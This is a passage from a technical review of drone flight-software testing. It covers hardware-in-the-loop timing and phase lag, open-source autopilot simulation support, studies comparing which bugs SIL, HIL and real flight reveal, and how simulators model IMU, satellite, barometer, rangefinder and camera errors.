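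A rotating table gives the estimator the right rotation rates but the wrong accelerations. When a real drone tilts by 20° and accelerates sideways, the only force its accelerometer measures, apart from drag, is thrust. Thrust points straight out of the top of the drone, so the sideways axis reads zero. On a table tilted by 20°, the same axis reads 9.81 × sin 20° ≈ 3.4 m/s², because the table supports the IMU against gravity. The table is therefore suitable for testing the gyroscopes, but the accelerometer readings for a moving drone have to come from the simulator.

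| How readings enter | What runs | What the test bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| As messages | Estimator, controllers, failsafes, real processor and scheduler | Sensors, their drivers, buses and interrupts |
| As electrical signals | The same, plus the drivers, buses and interrupts | The sensor chips |
| By physical stimulation | The whole chain, including the sensors | Conditions the equipment cannot create, such as sustained acceleration |

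Motor commands can also reach the simulator in two ways. PX4's HIL mode returns them as messages and bypasses the motor output driver, while the FPGA can read the electrical pulses that would otherwise go to the motors.

### A timing budget

Some of the delay in a HIL rig does not occur on the aircraft. An older PX4 guide, *HITL Simulation*, sets the connection to 921,600 baud and the simulator to 250 updates a second, which gives a control period of 4 milliseconds. The MAVLink message with the IMU, magnetometer and barometer readings is up to 77 bytes long, and the one with the motor commands is up to 93. A serial cable sends ten bits per byte, so the messages take up to 0.84 and 1.01 milliseconds to send. The other figures in this budget are illustrative assumptions.

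| Step | HIL rig | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator calculates motion and readings | 1.00 ms | none |
| Readings travel to the processor | 0.84 ms | 0.10 ms |
| Driver or message decoder | 0.20 ms | 0.10 ms |
| Estimator and controllers | 1.00 ms | 1.00 ms |
| Commands travel to the motors or the simulator | 1.01 ms | 0.10 ms |
| Total | 4.05 ms | 1.30 ms |

The motor command reaches the simulator 0.05 milliseconds after the 4-millisecond period ends. The simulator has already started its next step with the old command, so the new one takes effect only after 8 milliseconds. On the aircraft it would take 1.3 milliseconds, so the rig adds 6.7 milliseconds of delay.

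Control engineers measure the effect of a delay as phase lag. For an oscillation at frequency *f*, a delay *d* adds a lag of 360° × *f* × *d*. If the drone's rate controller has to suppress oscillations up to about 8 Hz, the extra 6.7 milliseconds add 19° of lag at that frequency. Designers often leave a margin of 30 to 60° before the loop starts to oscillate indefinitely. A drone with a margin of 45° in the air would have only 26° on the rig, so the simulated drone may wobble where the real one would fly smoothly. If an engineer lowers the gains to stop the wobble, the real drone becomes sluggish.

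By the same formula, the half-millisecond delay in *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* adds only 1.4° of phase lag if it is constant. The delay should be dangerous mainly if the loop is already close to oscillating or if the delay varies a lot.

Small improvements to the rig can have a large effect. If the messages took 0.1 milliseconds less in total, the command would arrive just in time for the next step, and the added delay would fall from 6.7 to 2.7 milliseconds. A faster plant model also helps. In Dai and colleagues' rig, the model runs 5,000 times a second, so a command waits at most 0.2 milliseconds for the next step. PX4 advises against Wi-Fi because it is usually not reliable enough. The longest delay matters as well as the average. The longest round trip that Moore and colleagues measured between a companion computer and a flight controller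 was 84 milliseconds, which would span 21 control periods of 4 milliseconds each.

### Current support, and simulation on the flight controller itself

Both main open-source autopilots have moved away from HIL with an external simulator. Community volunteers maintain PX4's HIL support, and PX4 warns that it may not work with current versions. It covers one quadrotor and one vertical take-off plane, both only in Gazebo Classic, which PX4's core team is phasing out. *Hardware Simulation* still lists a second simulator, jMAVSim, but PX4 has removed it from its development version.

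ArduPilot has dropped this kind of HIL. Its *HITL Simulators* page is labeled "Archived, no longer supported". In a forum thread, *HITL workflow with RealFlight and Pixhawk 4 (HIL_MODE missing in recent firmware)*, a user reports that the setting for it exists in version 4.0.9 of the plane software but not in 4.6.3.

Both projects now offer simulation on the flight controller itself. The board runs the plant model alongside the autopilot and passes the readings internally, which eliminates cable delays. However, the plant model uses processor time that would be free in flight, so the timing differs from that of a real flight. The physics also has to be simple. A reply in *Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) with Cube Orange+ and FlightGear*, another forum thread, describes ArduPilot's onboard flight model as very basic.

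PX4 uses its built-in simulator, SIH, for hardware-in-the-loop tests. According to PX4's *SIH on Flight Controller Hardware*, some boards' default firmware leaves SIH out because it does not fit into their flash memory. PX4 1.18 introduced px4bench, a set of automatic tests that loads new firmware onto a real board, checks start-up, storage and communication, and can then fly a complete simulated mission. Manufacturers can repeat the same tests on every new firmware version before installing it in an aircraft.

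ArduPilot's *Simulation on Hardware* recommends the method for checking the structure of a mission, the movement of control surfaces, physical failsafes such as parachutes, and radio links under real traffic. After removing the propellers, testers can let the real servos and motors move during the simulated flight. The method is a poor test of the state estimator because the instructions set the parameter AHRS_EKF_TYPE to 10, which in ArduPilot's code replaces the Kalman filter's estimate with the simulator's true attitude and position. A badly tuned filter would therefore not affect the simulated flight. Returning to real flight is also risky because the simulated and real aircraft share one set of stored parameters but need different sensor calibrations. ArduPilot tells testers to wipe and reload the parameters each time they switch between simulation and real flight.

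### Companion computers in the loop

Many autonomous drones have a companion computer as well as a flight controller, so a bench test of the flight controller alone covers only part of the system. The companion computer may be the weaker part, as the Jetson Nano was in Schroder and colleagues' landing tests.

In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation Framework for the Evaluation of Autonomous Flight Functions*, Pla Guerrero, Hegde and colleagues put both the flight controller and the onboard computer in the loop. The flight controller, a Pixhawk, ran PX4, and the onboard computer passed data between the Pixhawk and the simulator. The onboard computer's main task was to work out the drone's position from camera images using visual SLAM, which builds a map of the surroundings and locates the camera in it. The drone closely followed a planned route around a simulated Tower of London, with small deviations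 at two waypoints.

But the simulator could not do everything in real time. Pla Guerrero and colleagues had to switch off gusts and turbulence, and the flight model exchanged data with the onboard computer only ten times a second. Unless something fills the gaps between exchanges, a 250 Hz control loop runs 25 times on each set of readings. They rendered the camera images after the flight, by replaying the recorded path, so the position estimated from them never influenced the flight. In the London test, that position was 20 metres off at the end. In a closed loop, such an error could have steered the drone into a building. Part of the error came from the simulation, because the ground flickered and buildings appeared suddenly in the images.

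### A real drone in an empty room

Another approach is to fly a real drone and simulate only what it sees. The drone flies in an empty room, where motion-capture cameras track its position and attitude. A computer renders what the drone's camera would see from the same place in a virtual scene, and the flight software uses this image. The motors, air, vibration and IMU readings are real, but the drone can hit the virtual trees and walls without damage. FlightGoggles, a simulator from 2019, was an early system of this kind.

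Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement in *E2E-Fly* to check neural networks that turn sensor data directly into flight commands. They test each network first in a second simulator, AirSim, then on a real quadrotor among virtual obstacles, and finally in free flight. The rendering has to be fast, because at 30 images a second, a drone flying at 5 m/s would move 17 cm between images. The virtual obstacles reduce the risk of early crashes, but the real camera isn't used with them, so problems such as glare or a dirty lens can appear only in free flight.

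Sending the position from the motion-capture system through the simulator and back to the drone takes time. Pant, Lin and colleagues measured the delays in *MIXED-SENSE* (2024) while simulating a satellite receiver for a real drone in a large indoor hall. Motion capture took 6.0 milliseconds on average, the simulator Gazebo 16.0 and the Wi-Fi link 4.6. The total was 27.4 milliseconds, slightly more than the sum of the three. A typical satellite receiver has a longer delay, about 100 milliseconds, so the rig's own delay did no harm, and they added 73 milliseconds to match the receiver.

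This works only for sensors that are slower than the rig. An IMU is far faster, which is one reason to keep the real one on the drone. Camera images can also arrive too late. If the drone turns at 200°/s, a 27-millisecond delay puts the scene about 5° out of position. If the real camera has a shorter delay, the software has to handle an error that wouldn't occur in ordinary flight.

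## Which bugs each test setup reveals and which it hides

A simulated test can reveal a bug only if it runs the faulty code and the bug has some effect in the simulated world. To study how often this happens, some researchers have collected bugs that developers had already fixed and worked out what it takes to trigger them, while others have put the same bugs into several setups and compared the results.

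### 228 bugs from ArduPilot's history

Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, expected most real bugs to be hard to reproduce in simulation. To check, they searched ArduPilot's change history, in which developers describe every change (called a commit) in a short text. They began with 29,081 commits from before October 2017 and narrowed them down in four steps:

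- 24,897 changed C++ code;
- 2,213 of these had "bug" or "fix" in the description;
- 414 of these concerned the control code for copters, planes or ground rovers;
- 333 remained after they removed descriptions that suggested a change to the documentation, the build system or the code's appearance.

Two researchers read the 333 commits independently, and a third person settled their 57 disagreements. This left 228 bug fixes, and the researchers asked seven questions about each bug.

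| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the bug need physical hardware? | 10 bugs (4%) |
| Does it need several events at the same time? | 13 (6%) |
| Which inputs trigger it? | Ground-station commands alone are enough for 106 (46%) |
| When does it appear? | 184 (81%) in normal operation, 10 (4%) in failsafe or recovery, the rest during start-up, tuning or a reboot |
| Does it need a particular configuration? | 81 (36%) |
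| Does it depend on surroundings, such as wind or obstacles? | 22 (10%) |
| What does it affect? | 205 (90%) change the vehicle's behaviour, 17 affect only logs or status messages, 6 crash the program |

Of the ten hardware bugs, five were in code for a specific platform, four affected lights or sounds, and one appeared only on boards with little memory. Many of the other bugs were simple. For example, a copter that received two commands in a row to arm (enable its motors) and then one to disarm could not arm again. Timperley and colleagues conclude that SIL tests could detect most bugs.

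Of the 81 configuration bugs, some appear only if the developer compiles the code with certain options and others only with certain parameter values, so running every simulated mission with the default settings can miss them. Ten on/off options already allow 1,024 combinations, and a test server can usually cover only a small part of these.

The 4% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all bugs that need hardware. The researchers mostly judged bugs by reading the fix, and ran the faulty version only in some cases. The third filter also removed most of the code that deals with hardware, because ArduPilot keeps its sensor drivers and state estimator in shared libraries, outside the control code for each vehicle type.

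The sample also contains only bugs that someone had found and fixed, so it may leave out a timing bug that causes one unexplained crash in a thousand flights. If developers find most bugs in simulation, most bugs in the sample will be ones that simulation can find. For many of the 228 bugs, it was unclear whether they had first appeared in simulation or in the field. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* offers some evidence of such a bias. It used simulation to examine bugs in how ArduPilot and PX4 handle sensor readings, and found that the projects' records understated how common and serious these bugs were.

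### Later studies of PX4 and ArduPilot

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, collected 569 bugs from issue reports, including bugs outside the vehicle control code. Of the 168 they classified as specific to drones, 29 (17.3%) were defects in hardware drivers. Those 29 make up 5% of all 569 bugs, close to the figure for ArduPilot. But some bugs in their other categories also depended on hardware. In one, the driver for a barometer chip converted the pressure reading before the temperature reading, although the pressure formula needs a result from the temperature conversion. The two lines of code share no variable, so the order looks harmless, and a developer noticed the mistake only while working with the chip's data sheet. A SIL test on a desktop build would miss this bug, like any other in a driver.

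Wang and colleagues could also determine how developers had found the cause of 35 PX4 bugs. The developers used flight logs in 21 cases and reproduced the bug in only three. So even if simulation can reproduce most bugs, PX4's developers rarely seem to have found the causes that way.

A later study by the same group, *An Exploratory Investigation of Log Anomalies in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), examined 178 bugs with available flight logs. Twelve had caused crashes, and five of these involved a missing or wrong limit on a value in the code. In one of the five, temperature changes caused a small error in the measured vertical acceleration. The error grew during the flight until the state estimator could no longer handle it, and the drone crashed. A simulator can reproduce this crash only if its accelerometer model includes the effect of temperature.

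Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)possible*, looked for unknown bugs rather than ones already fixed. They built a system of AI agents that reads the code of PX4 and ArduPilot, proposes possible flaws, writes a SIL test for each and checks the resulting log. After a manual review, they confirmed 105 new flaws. One PX4 flaw appears when an operator changes the altitude of the home position during flight. For example, if home is 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres above home, the drone flies to 150 metres. If the operator then raises the home altitude to 110 metres, PX4 still steers to 150 metres but checks for arrival at 160. PX4 therefore never registers the arrival, and the drone circles indefinitely.

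The agents had proposed 428 flaws, and the system set aside 235 of them (55%) because a SIL test could not show the effect needed to confirm them, for instance on a camera mount or a gripper. This figure is compatible with the 4% in ArduPilot's history because the 235 are untested suspicions, many about commands for attached equipment, while the 228 are confirmed bugs in vehicle control code. Both studies suggest that SIL tests are good at finding errors in flight logic but poor at finding errors in how the software operates its hardware.

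None of these studies covers the planning and vision software on companion computers in any depth. Much of that software uses ROS, and *ROBUST* (Timperley, 2024) provides recreations of 221 ROS bugs from seven systems.

### The same ten bugs in three setups

Bug histories cannot show whether a HIL test would have caught a bug that a SIL test missed. To investigate this, Mandrioli and colleagues put ten bugs, one at a time, into the software of a Crazyflie 2.1 and ran each version in SIL, in HIL and in real flight. The Crazyflie is a palm-sized quadrotor with open-source software and hardware. Theirs had an IMU, a downward-facing camera for optical flow and a laser rangefinder. Two of the bugs came from the Crazyflie's own history, and the researchers wrote the other eight based on surveys of common faults in robots.

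Their SIL setup used the emulator Renode, which ran the program compiled for the drone's chip, including the IMU driver. Their HIL setup used the drone's own board and a debugger. Each time the software was about to read the IMU, the debugger stopped the processor. A script then read the motor commands, advanced the plant model by one millisecond, wrote the new sensor values into the board's memory and let the processor continue. Both setups used the same plant model.

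Each test flight lasted ten seconds. The drone had to climb to 0.5 metres, move 0.2 metres along the x-axis after two seconds, and after six seconds return to its original x position while moving 0.2 metres along the y-axis. The researchers scored it by the integrated squared error (ISE), which adds up the squared distance between the target position *r* and the actual position *p* over the whole flight:

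*ISE = Σ |r(t) − p(t)|²*

A drone that never takes off is 0.5 metres too low for ten seconds and 0.2 metres off to the side for eight seconds. Adding up the squared errors once per millisecond gives a score of 10,000 × 0.25 + 8,000 × 0.04 = 2,820. The first bug in the table below keeps the drone on the ground, and its score in simulation is 2,813.

The simulated runs are repeatable, so the researchers treated any increase of more than a few units as a failure. In real flight they allowed 20 units for natural variation, after first flying the unmodified software 30 times. Four of those flights crashed for no clear reason. The researchers also compared the plots by eye. The real drone had no external position measurement, so its score uses the drone's own position estimate.

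| Bug | SIL | HIL | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified software) | 134 | 135 | 202 |
| Motor commands rounded down to zero | fail (2,813) | fail (2,813) | fail (2,488) |
| Position estimate starts 1.5 m off | fail (1,856) | fail (1,869) | fail (1,400) |
| Optical flow correction uses inconsistent gyroscope data | fail (4,758) | fail (4,130) | fail (3,954) |
| Estimator overwrites values it still needs | pass (134) | pass (134) | pass (214) |
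| Accelerometer bytes in the wrong order | fail (2,841) | pass (134) | fail (210,345) |
| Gyroscope axes exchanged | fail (13,464) | pass (134) | fail (272,562) |
| Operating system's clock 20% slow | pass (133) | pass (135) | fail (245) |
| Estimator waits for a fixed time instead of for the IMU | fail (172,849) | pass (139) | pass (200) |
| Optical flow interval measured with another timer | fail (131,575) | pass (136) | pass (202) |
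| Two definitions of one motor variable | fail (157) | fail (192) | pass (218) |

### Why the results differ

The first three bugs affect calculations that run the same way in every setup. In the first, the code converts a motor command between 0 and 1 to a whole number, so the result is always zero. In the second, the drone flies 1.5 metres to the wrong side, and the estimator cannot correct the error without an absolute position measurement. In the third, the code that removes the effect of rotation from the optical flow takes its gyroscope readings from a queue that other code also uses. As a result, the speed estimate is sometimes wrong, and the drone swings back and forth.

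The second bug also raises doubt about how the scores were calculated. A simulated drone that stays 1.5 metres from its target for most of the flight should score around 20,000, but the published figure is 1,856. The lower figure would make sense if the simulated score also used the drone's own estimate, which starts 1.5 metres off and soon settles on the target. Both scoring methods reveal this bug, but a score based on the estimate could miss a position error that develops slowly.

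No setup revealed the fourth bug, in which the estimator updates a list of values one by one and uses new values where it needs the old ones. Suppose the code should replace *x* with *x + y* and *y* with *x − y*. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, the correct result is 3 and −1, but code that overwrites *x* first gets 3 and 1. On the Crazyflie, sensor feedback corrected the resulting errors so well that the flight looked normal. Mandrioli and colleagues warn that the bug could matter in other conditions, such as wind. A unit test of this calculation would find the bug.

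Both IMU bugs made the drone crash immediately in SIL and in real flight but caused a false pass in HIL. One bug put the bytes in the wrong order, so a raw reading of 256 became 1. The other swapped the gyroscope axes, so the software treated a roll as a pitch and corrected the wrong axis. The HIL setup hid both bugs because it bypassed the driver and wrote its sensor values directly into memory, so the faulty lines never ran.

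The slow clock caused a false pass in both simulated setups. The operating system's clock should tick 1,000 times a second, but this bug reduced it to 800. Both setups advanced the plant model by one millisecond per tick, so the simulated drone slowed down along with the software, whereas a real drone keeps falling at the normal rate. The bug had a small effect in flight, raising the score by as much as a constant extra error of under 7 centimetres would. Mandrioli and colleagues flew each bug only once, so the clock explanation is stronger evidence of a false pass than the score.

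The next two rows are false alarms in SIL. Normally, the estimator runs when the IMU signals new data. One change made it wait for a fixed time instead, and the other measured the interval between optical flow readings with a different timer. Neither change affected the real drone, whose timers agree well enough. In Renode, the operating system's clock sometimes failed to advance when the emulator ran for a millisecond, so the timers drifted apart. Speed is distance divided by time, so if the ground moves 1 centimetre in 10 milliseconds but the timer records 12 milliseconds, the software calculates 0.83 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

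These alarms would still have been worth investigating. PX4 once had a real bug of this kind, which Wang and colleagues describe in their study of flight logs. The software added up gyroscope data over a different interval from the optical flow data, and the drone slowly drifted.

The last bug is a false alarm in both SIL and HIL. One part of the software stores a motor command as a fraction, while another expects a whole number. No code reads that variable in real flight. The simulated setups used it to decide whether the drone was on the ground, because they could not read the commands from the motor hardware. As a result, the estimator corrected for ground contact at the wrong times.

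### Do the setups form a ladder?

A more realistic test setup does not always find every bug that a less realistic one finds. In a study by Mandrioli and colleagues, SIL revealed two IMU bugs that caused real crashes, and HIL missed both. They conclude that the setups do not form a strict hierarchy, although engineers often describe them as one and earlier publications call them "testing levels". They advise teams to make the setups differ as much as possible in what they leave out, instead of making each one as detailed as possible.

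Their main argument for this advice is that differences help locate a bug, as in their example of the oscillating motor. For the two IMU bugs, the different results in SIL and HIL suggest that the fault is in the driver. If both setups had run the driver, both tests would have failed and the developer would have had a larger area to search. But this helps only if at least one setup reveals the bug. Before a first flight, a team may reasonably prefer two setups that overlap, in case one has an unnoticed flaw.

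The experiment disproves the general rule by counterexample, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a good HIL rig finds more bugs than SIL. According to the researchers' analysis, dedicated hardware connected to the board's pins would have run the IMU driver and read the real motor outputs, and a plant model running in real time would have exposed the slow clock. With both improvements, HIL should have matched real flight on all ten bugs. Dai and colleagues' rig, which imitates the sensor chips electrically, comes close to this design.

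The SIL results depend just as much on the design. The usual desktop builds of PX4 and ArduPilot don't run the sensor drivers, so they would miss both IMU bugs. If a team combined such a build with a HIL rig that sends sensor readings as messages, every simulated test would miss the two bugs, and the drone would crash on its first flight. Emulating the chip avoids this but is far too slow for flying hundreds of missions after each code change. Mandrioli and colleagues report that a SIL test of this ten-second flight could take up to 12 hours, while a HIL test took less than about two hours.

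The dispute is partly about what counts as revealing a bug. If only failures in real flight count, flight ranks highest by definition, and the motor variable is a false alarm. If defects in the code count, the motor variable is a real defect that SIL revealed and flight did not. It happened to be harmless, but a later version of the software might start to read that variable.

The ten bugs were not a random sample, so the table cannot show how often each setup misses bugs. Mandrioli and colleagues excluded memory leaks and communication faults because they wanted to study the control loop. Those are among the bugs where a real board has the clearest advantage over a desktop computer, so leaving them out probably makes HIL look weaker than it is. The Crazyflie is very light and reacts quickly, which makes it sensitive to timing. A heavier drone might fly normally with a clock that is 20% slow.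 A drone with several processors or redundant sensors could have timing bugs that the Crazyflie cannot have.

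## Simulated sensor streams: from ideal values to realistic readings

The plant model contains the drone's exact position, speed and attitude, which no real sensor measures exactly. The simulator therefore needs a sensor model, which calculates what a perfect sensor would read and then adds the errors that a healthy sensor of that type makes. Moore and colleagues put the sensor model in a separate module of ROSflight's simulator, so a tester can change one sensor without changing the physics model.

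Even the first stage has to account for where the sensor is mounted. An accelerometer 5 cm from the centre of mass also measures acceleration from the drone's rotation, about 2 m/s² at 360°/s. *A Chip-Level Testing Platform of Unmanned Vehicle Autopilot Systems* models this effect, along with small errors in the scale and alignment of each axis.

### Bias and white noise in the IMU

The usual IMU model adds two errors to the true value. One is a bias that wanders slowly, and the other is white noise, which is independent from one reading to the next. With a time step Δt, the simulator calculates:

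- *bias(k) = bias(k−1) + K · √Δt · u(k)*
- *reading(k) = truth(k) + bias(k) + (N / √Δt) · w(k)*

Here *u* and *w* are fresh random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, *K* determines how fast the bias wanders, and *N* is the noise density. Data sheets give a density because the noise in a single reading depends on the sampling rate.

A gyroscope with a noise density of 0.01°/s/√Hz, sampled at 400 Hz, has a time step of 0.0025 seconds, so each reading has noise of 0.01 / √0.0025 = 0.2°/s. Integrating the readings over 100 seconds adds up 40,000 errors of about 0.0005° each. Their signs are random, so most of them cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of their number, to 0.0005 × 200 = 0.1°. A constant bias of 0.1°/s is half as large as the noise in one reading, but it never cancels, so the angle is 10° wrong after 100 seconds.

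Users can easily enter the wrong number. MVSim, a robot simulator, uses the same two equations but takes the noise per reading as input, so a user who enters the density of 0.01 gets noise 20 times too weak. A sensor's internal filter also affects the noise per reading. Project Aria's *IMU Noise Model*, which describes the sensors in a pair of research glasses, lists a gyroscope with the same density as the example. The gyroscope's filter passes only frequencies up to 116 Hz, so the noise per reading is 0.01 × √116 ≈ 0.11°/s.

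The bias is harder to model than the noise. Project Aria adds a random offset each time the device is switched on. A simulator that starts every flight with zero bias leaves out this offset. A random walk spreads without limit, so the chip-level platform uses a process that pulls the bias back toward zero. Both models are approximations, and *Learning IMU Bias with Diffusion Model* (2025), which lists temperature, impacts and vibration among the causes of bias, describes an exact formula as almost impossible.

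Some simulations omit sensor errors such as noise or drift. According to a reply in the forum thread *ArduCopter-Gazebo SITL Sensor Simulations*, ArduPilot's Gazebo models add no IMU noise unless the user edits the model file. In *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), a study of a vertical take-off drone, the simulated IMU had noise but no artificial gyroscope drift. A test without this drift cannot show whether the state estimator would correct it.

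### Finding the parameters with Allan variance

The standard way to measure these errors is to leave the sensor motionless for hours and calculate the Allan variance of the recording. *MoE-Gyro* (2025), a paper on reducing gyroscope noise, gives the formula:

*σ²(τ) = Σ (x̄(i+1) − x̄(i))² / (2(M − 1))*

To calculate the Allan deviation, engineers cut a sensor recording into *M* blocks of length *τ*, average the readings in each block, and subtract each average from the next. For example, block averages of 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.16°/s give differences of 0.04, −0.02 and 0.04°/s. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0036, and dividing by twice the number of differences (2 × 3) gives 0.0006. The Allan deviation is the square root, about 0.024°/s.

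Repeating this for many block lengths produces a curve. Short blocks mainly show white noise, which shrinks as the blocks get longer. In long blocks the wandering bias dominates, and longer averaging makes the deviation larger. MathWorks' *Inertial Sensor Noise Analysis Using Allan Variance* reads three parameters from the curve, plotted on logarithmic axes:

| Part of the curve | Error | Allan deviation | Where to read the parameter |
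|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with slope −1/2 | White noise, density *N* | *N / √τ* | On the line at *τ* = 1 s |
| Flat | Bias instability *B*, the slow drift that limits averaging | 0.664 *B* | Height of the flat part, divided by 0.664 |
| Rises with slope +1/2 | Random walk of the bias, *K* | *K · √(τ/3)* | On the line at *τ* = 3 s |

MathWorks tested the method on a six-hour recording. A gyroscope simulated with the three parameters produced nearly the same curve as the real one, but showed slightly less noise because the model left out temperature effects and rounding.

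The curve can also expose a poor sensor model. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) compared a real IMU with two models in an underwater simulator, using more than nine hours of data. The simulator's original model had about three times as much white noise as the corrected one, but almost no bias drift. Its readings would look worse on a short plot but would be an easier test over a long mission. The paper describes the original model's bias instability as negligible, although the published value (about 3 × 10⁻⁵ rad/s) is larger than the range for the corrected model. That value probably reflects leftover white noise, which alone would produce it after about 45 minutes of averaging.

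Reading the parameters is less exact than the table suggests. Project Aria's engineers found 24 hours of data too short to determine the random walk, so they start from the lowest point of the curve and multiply it by a tuning factor. *The Setting of IMU Parameters in Kalman Filtering-based Information Fusion* (2026) also calls for extra tuning of the bias setting. *Conservative Estimation of Inertial Sensor Errors Using Allan Variance Data* (2023) warns that data sheets describe a type of sensor, not the individual one on the drone. It adds that a best-fit curve underestimates the noise at some block lengths, which makes a Kalman filter overconfident. It recommends calculating an upper limit for each point, with 95% confidence, and fitting a curve that never falls below those limits.

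Testers should be wary of using the same noise parameters in both the simulator and the state estimator. The estimator's assumptions about noise then match the simulated sensor exactly, which never happens in flight.

### Vibration

A motionless recording leaves out what may be the largest IMU error on a drone. In *Motor Angular Speed Preintegration for Multirotor UAV State Estimation*, Petrlík, Novák and colleagues (2026) recorded the accelerometer of a 3.2 kg quadrotor during take-off, hover and landing. In hover, the total acceleration reading should stay close to 9.81 m/s². The readings had a standard deviation of 3.26 m/s², compared with 0.30 m/s² for accelerations calculated from the rotor speeds. The accelerometers in Project Aria's glasses have white noise of about 0.016 m/s² per reading. Although the sensors differ, the 200-fold gap shows that a desk recording reveals little about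 an IMU in flight.

Vibration is concentrated at the propellers' frequencies, which change with their speed, so increasing the white noise in a simulated sensor doesn't reproduce it. Sampling can also make vibration appear at a lower frequency. If a 240 Hz vibration reaches a sensor that takes 250 readings a second, the readings show a 10 Hz oscillation, which the controller may correct for as if the drone were really moving.

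Filters reduce vibration in the IMU readings but add delay. In Petrlík and colleagues' flights, the filtered IMU acceleration lagged the commanded acceleration by 73 milliseconds, and the value calculated from rotor speeds lagged it by 63. Both figures include the drone's own response time, so only the 10-millisecond difference indicates the delay from filtering. If the simulator leaves out vibration, a weak filter works as well as a strong one, and the test can't show which one the real drone needs.

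Very strong vibration can exceed an accelerometer's range. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) reports this problem on a racing drone whose accelerometer could measure only up to ±16 g. The researchers solved it by putting soft damping pads under the flight controller. If the correct vertical reading alternates between 17 g and −15 g, its average is 1 g. But the sensor reports 16 g instead of 17 g, so the measured average falls to 0.5 g, and no later filter can restore the lost 0.5 g.

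ArduPilot's simulator can add vibration at the motors' frequency or at a fixed one. The tester sets the amplitude separately, and the vibration occurs only above a chosen throttle level (*Using Simulation Parameters to Control the Simulation*).

### Satellite positioning

The chip-level platform adds only white noise to satellite positions, but real position errors persist from one reading to the next. Suppose a receiver has an error of 1 metre and delivers ten positions a second. If the errors were independent, averaging ten seconds of data would reduce the error to 0.1 metres. Pegasus Simulator, a drone simulator, gives its satellite errors a default correlation time of 60 seconds, which would leave the same average about 0.97 metres off. A Kalman filter that assumes independent errors would greatly underestimate this error.

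Pant, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *An Open-Source Gazebo Plugin for GNSS Multipath Signal Emulation*, model the lasting error with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

*x(k+1) = x(k) + θ · (μ − x(k)) · Δt + σ · √Δt · w(k)*

At each step, the error *x* moves toward a mean *μ* at a rate *θ* and gets a random push of strength *σ*.

Buildings cause a different error by reflecting satellite signals. A receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to at least four satellites, and a reflected signal makes one of those distances too long. If a drone hovers 15 metres from a wall and the satellite is 60° above the horizon, on the side directly opposite the wall, the reflected path is 2 × 15 × cos 60° = 15 metres longer than the direct one. The error persists while the drone hovers there.

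To simulate such reflections, Pant and colleagues built a virtual Hong Kong from map data and placed satellites according to real orbital data. For each satellite, their program traces one line from the receiver toward the satellite and another in the direction from which a reflection would come. If it finds a reflection, it lengthens the measured distance. It then calculates the position as a receiver would. To run in real time, the program allows only one reflection per signal and assumes that the signal hits the wall at a right angle.

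### Measuring the difference with a state estimator

Comparing raw readings doesn't show whether a difference matters to the flight software, so in *Quantifying the Sim2real Gap for GPS and IMU Sensors*, Mahajan, Unjhawala and colleagues (2024) ran the same state estimator on real and simulated data. They drove a one-sixth-scale car across grass 30 times, in straight lines, curves and circles, and ten more times on sloping concrete. A high-grade navigation unit supplied the true speed.

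The score averages two distances between the real and simulated results, one for the sizes of the velocity errors and one for how noise-like the velocity estimates are. A score of zero would mean that the real and simulated results have the same distribution.

They first tested the IMU alone, by combining a simulated IMU with satellite data recorded on the real car. The score was 0.021, and in one pair of runs the velocity error was 0.200 m/s with the simulated IMU and 0.208 with the real one. They then compared five models of the satellite receiver:

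| Simulated position noise | Uncertainty passed to the estimator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Zero | 0.155 |
| Independent | Modelled | 0.063 |
| Random walk, pulled back toward the truth | Zero | 0.043 |
| Random walk, pulled back toward the truth | Modelled | 0.048 |
| None | Modelled | 0.039 |

Independent noise gave the least realistic results, partly because an uncertainty of zero made the estimator treat noisy positions as exact. Modelling the uncertainty improved the score to 0.063, but both random-walk models still did better.

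The model with no position noise scored best. The real receiver used correction signals that made it accurate to about 3 cm, so there was little noise to imitate. The same model would greatly overstate the accuracy of a receiver without such corrections. The good IMU result also may not apply to drones, because a small car has no propellers to shake the sensor.

### Barometer, magnetometer and distance sensors

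The chip-level platform models how wind changes the pressure at a barometer. If the full pressure of the oncoming air reaches the sensor, the height error is *v² / 2g*, or 5.1 metres at 10 m/s. A good housing reduces the error, but some may still appear whenever the drone speeds up.

The same platform gives the magnetometer the same types of error as the IMU: a slowly wandering bias, white noise, and scale and alignment errors. The simulated bias wanders at random, whereas the magnetic field from motor cables rises and falls with the current. Suppose the Earth's horizontal field is 20 microtesla and the cables add 2 microtesla at right angles to it at high throttle. The heading is then wrong by 5.7°, but it is almost correct when the motors are off, as they usually are during calibration.

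A simple rangefinder or lidar model (lidar scans the surroundings with a laser) traces a ray to the first surface and returns the distance, with some noise. This gets the geometry right, so a downward-facing rangefinder measures 10.6 metres when the drone is 10 metres up and tilted 20°. But a real laser sensor also needs enough light to come back. A dark roof may absorb too much of it, while calm water or glass can reflect the beam away, so the sensor reports nothing or the distance to a mirrored object. Raindrops and dust can return light before the beam reaches the ground. To include these effects, the model needs each surface's reflectivity and a description of what is in the air.

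### Cameras

An ordinary rendered image is sharp everywhere and shows a single instant, whereas a real camera collects light throughout its exposure. If a camera has 640 pixels across a 90° view, one degree covers about 7 pixels. When the drone turns at 100°/s, a 10-millisecond exposure smears each point over about 7 pixels. Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row. If that takes 20 milliseconds, the drone turns 2° between the top and bottom rows, and a vertical pole leans by about 14 pixels.

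*GaussGym* (2025), a simulator for walking robots, imitates motion blur by rendering several images along the camera's direction of motion and blending them. For a turning drone, the images would also have to differ in viewing direction. A simulator can imitate a rolling shutter by taking each row of pixels from a slightly later image than the row before.

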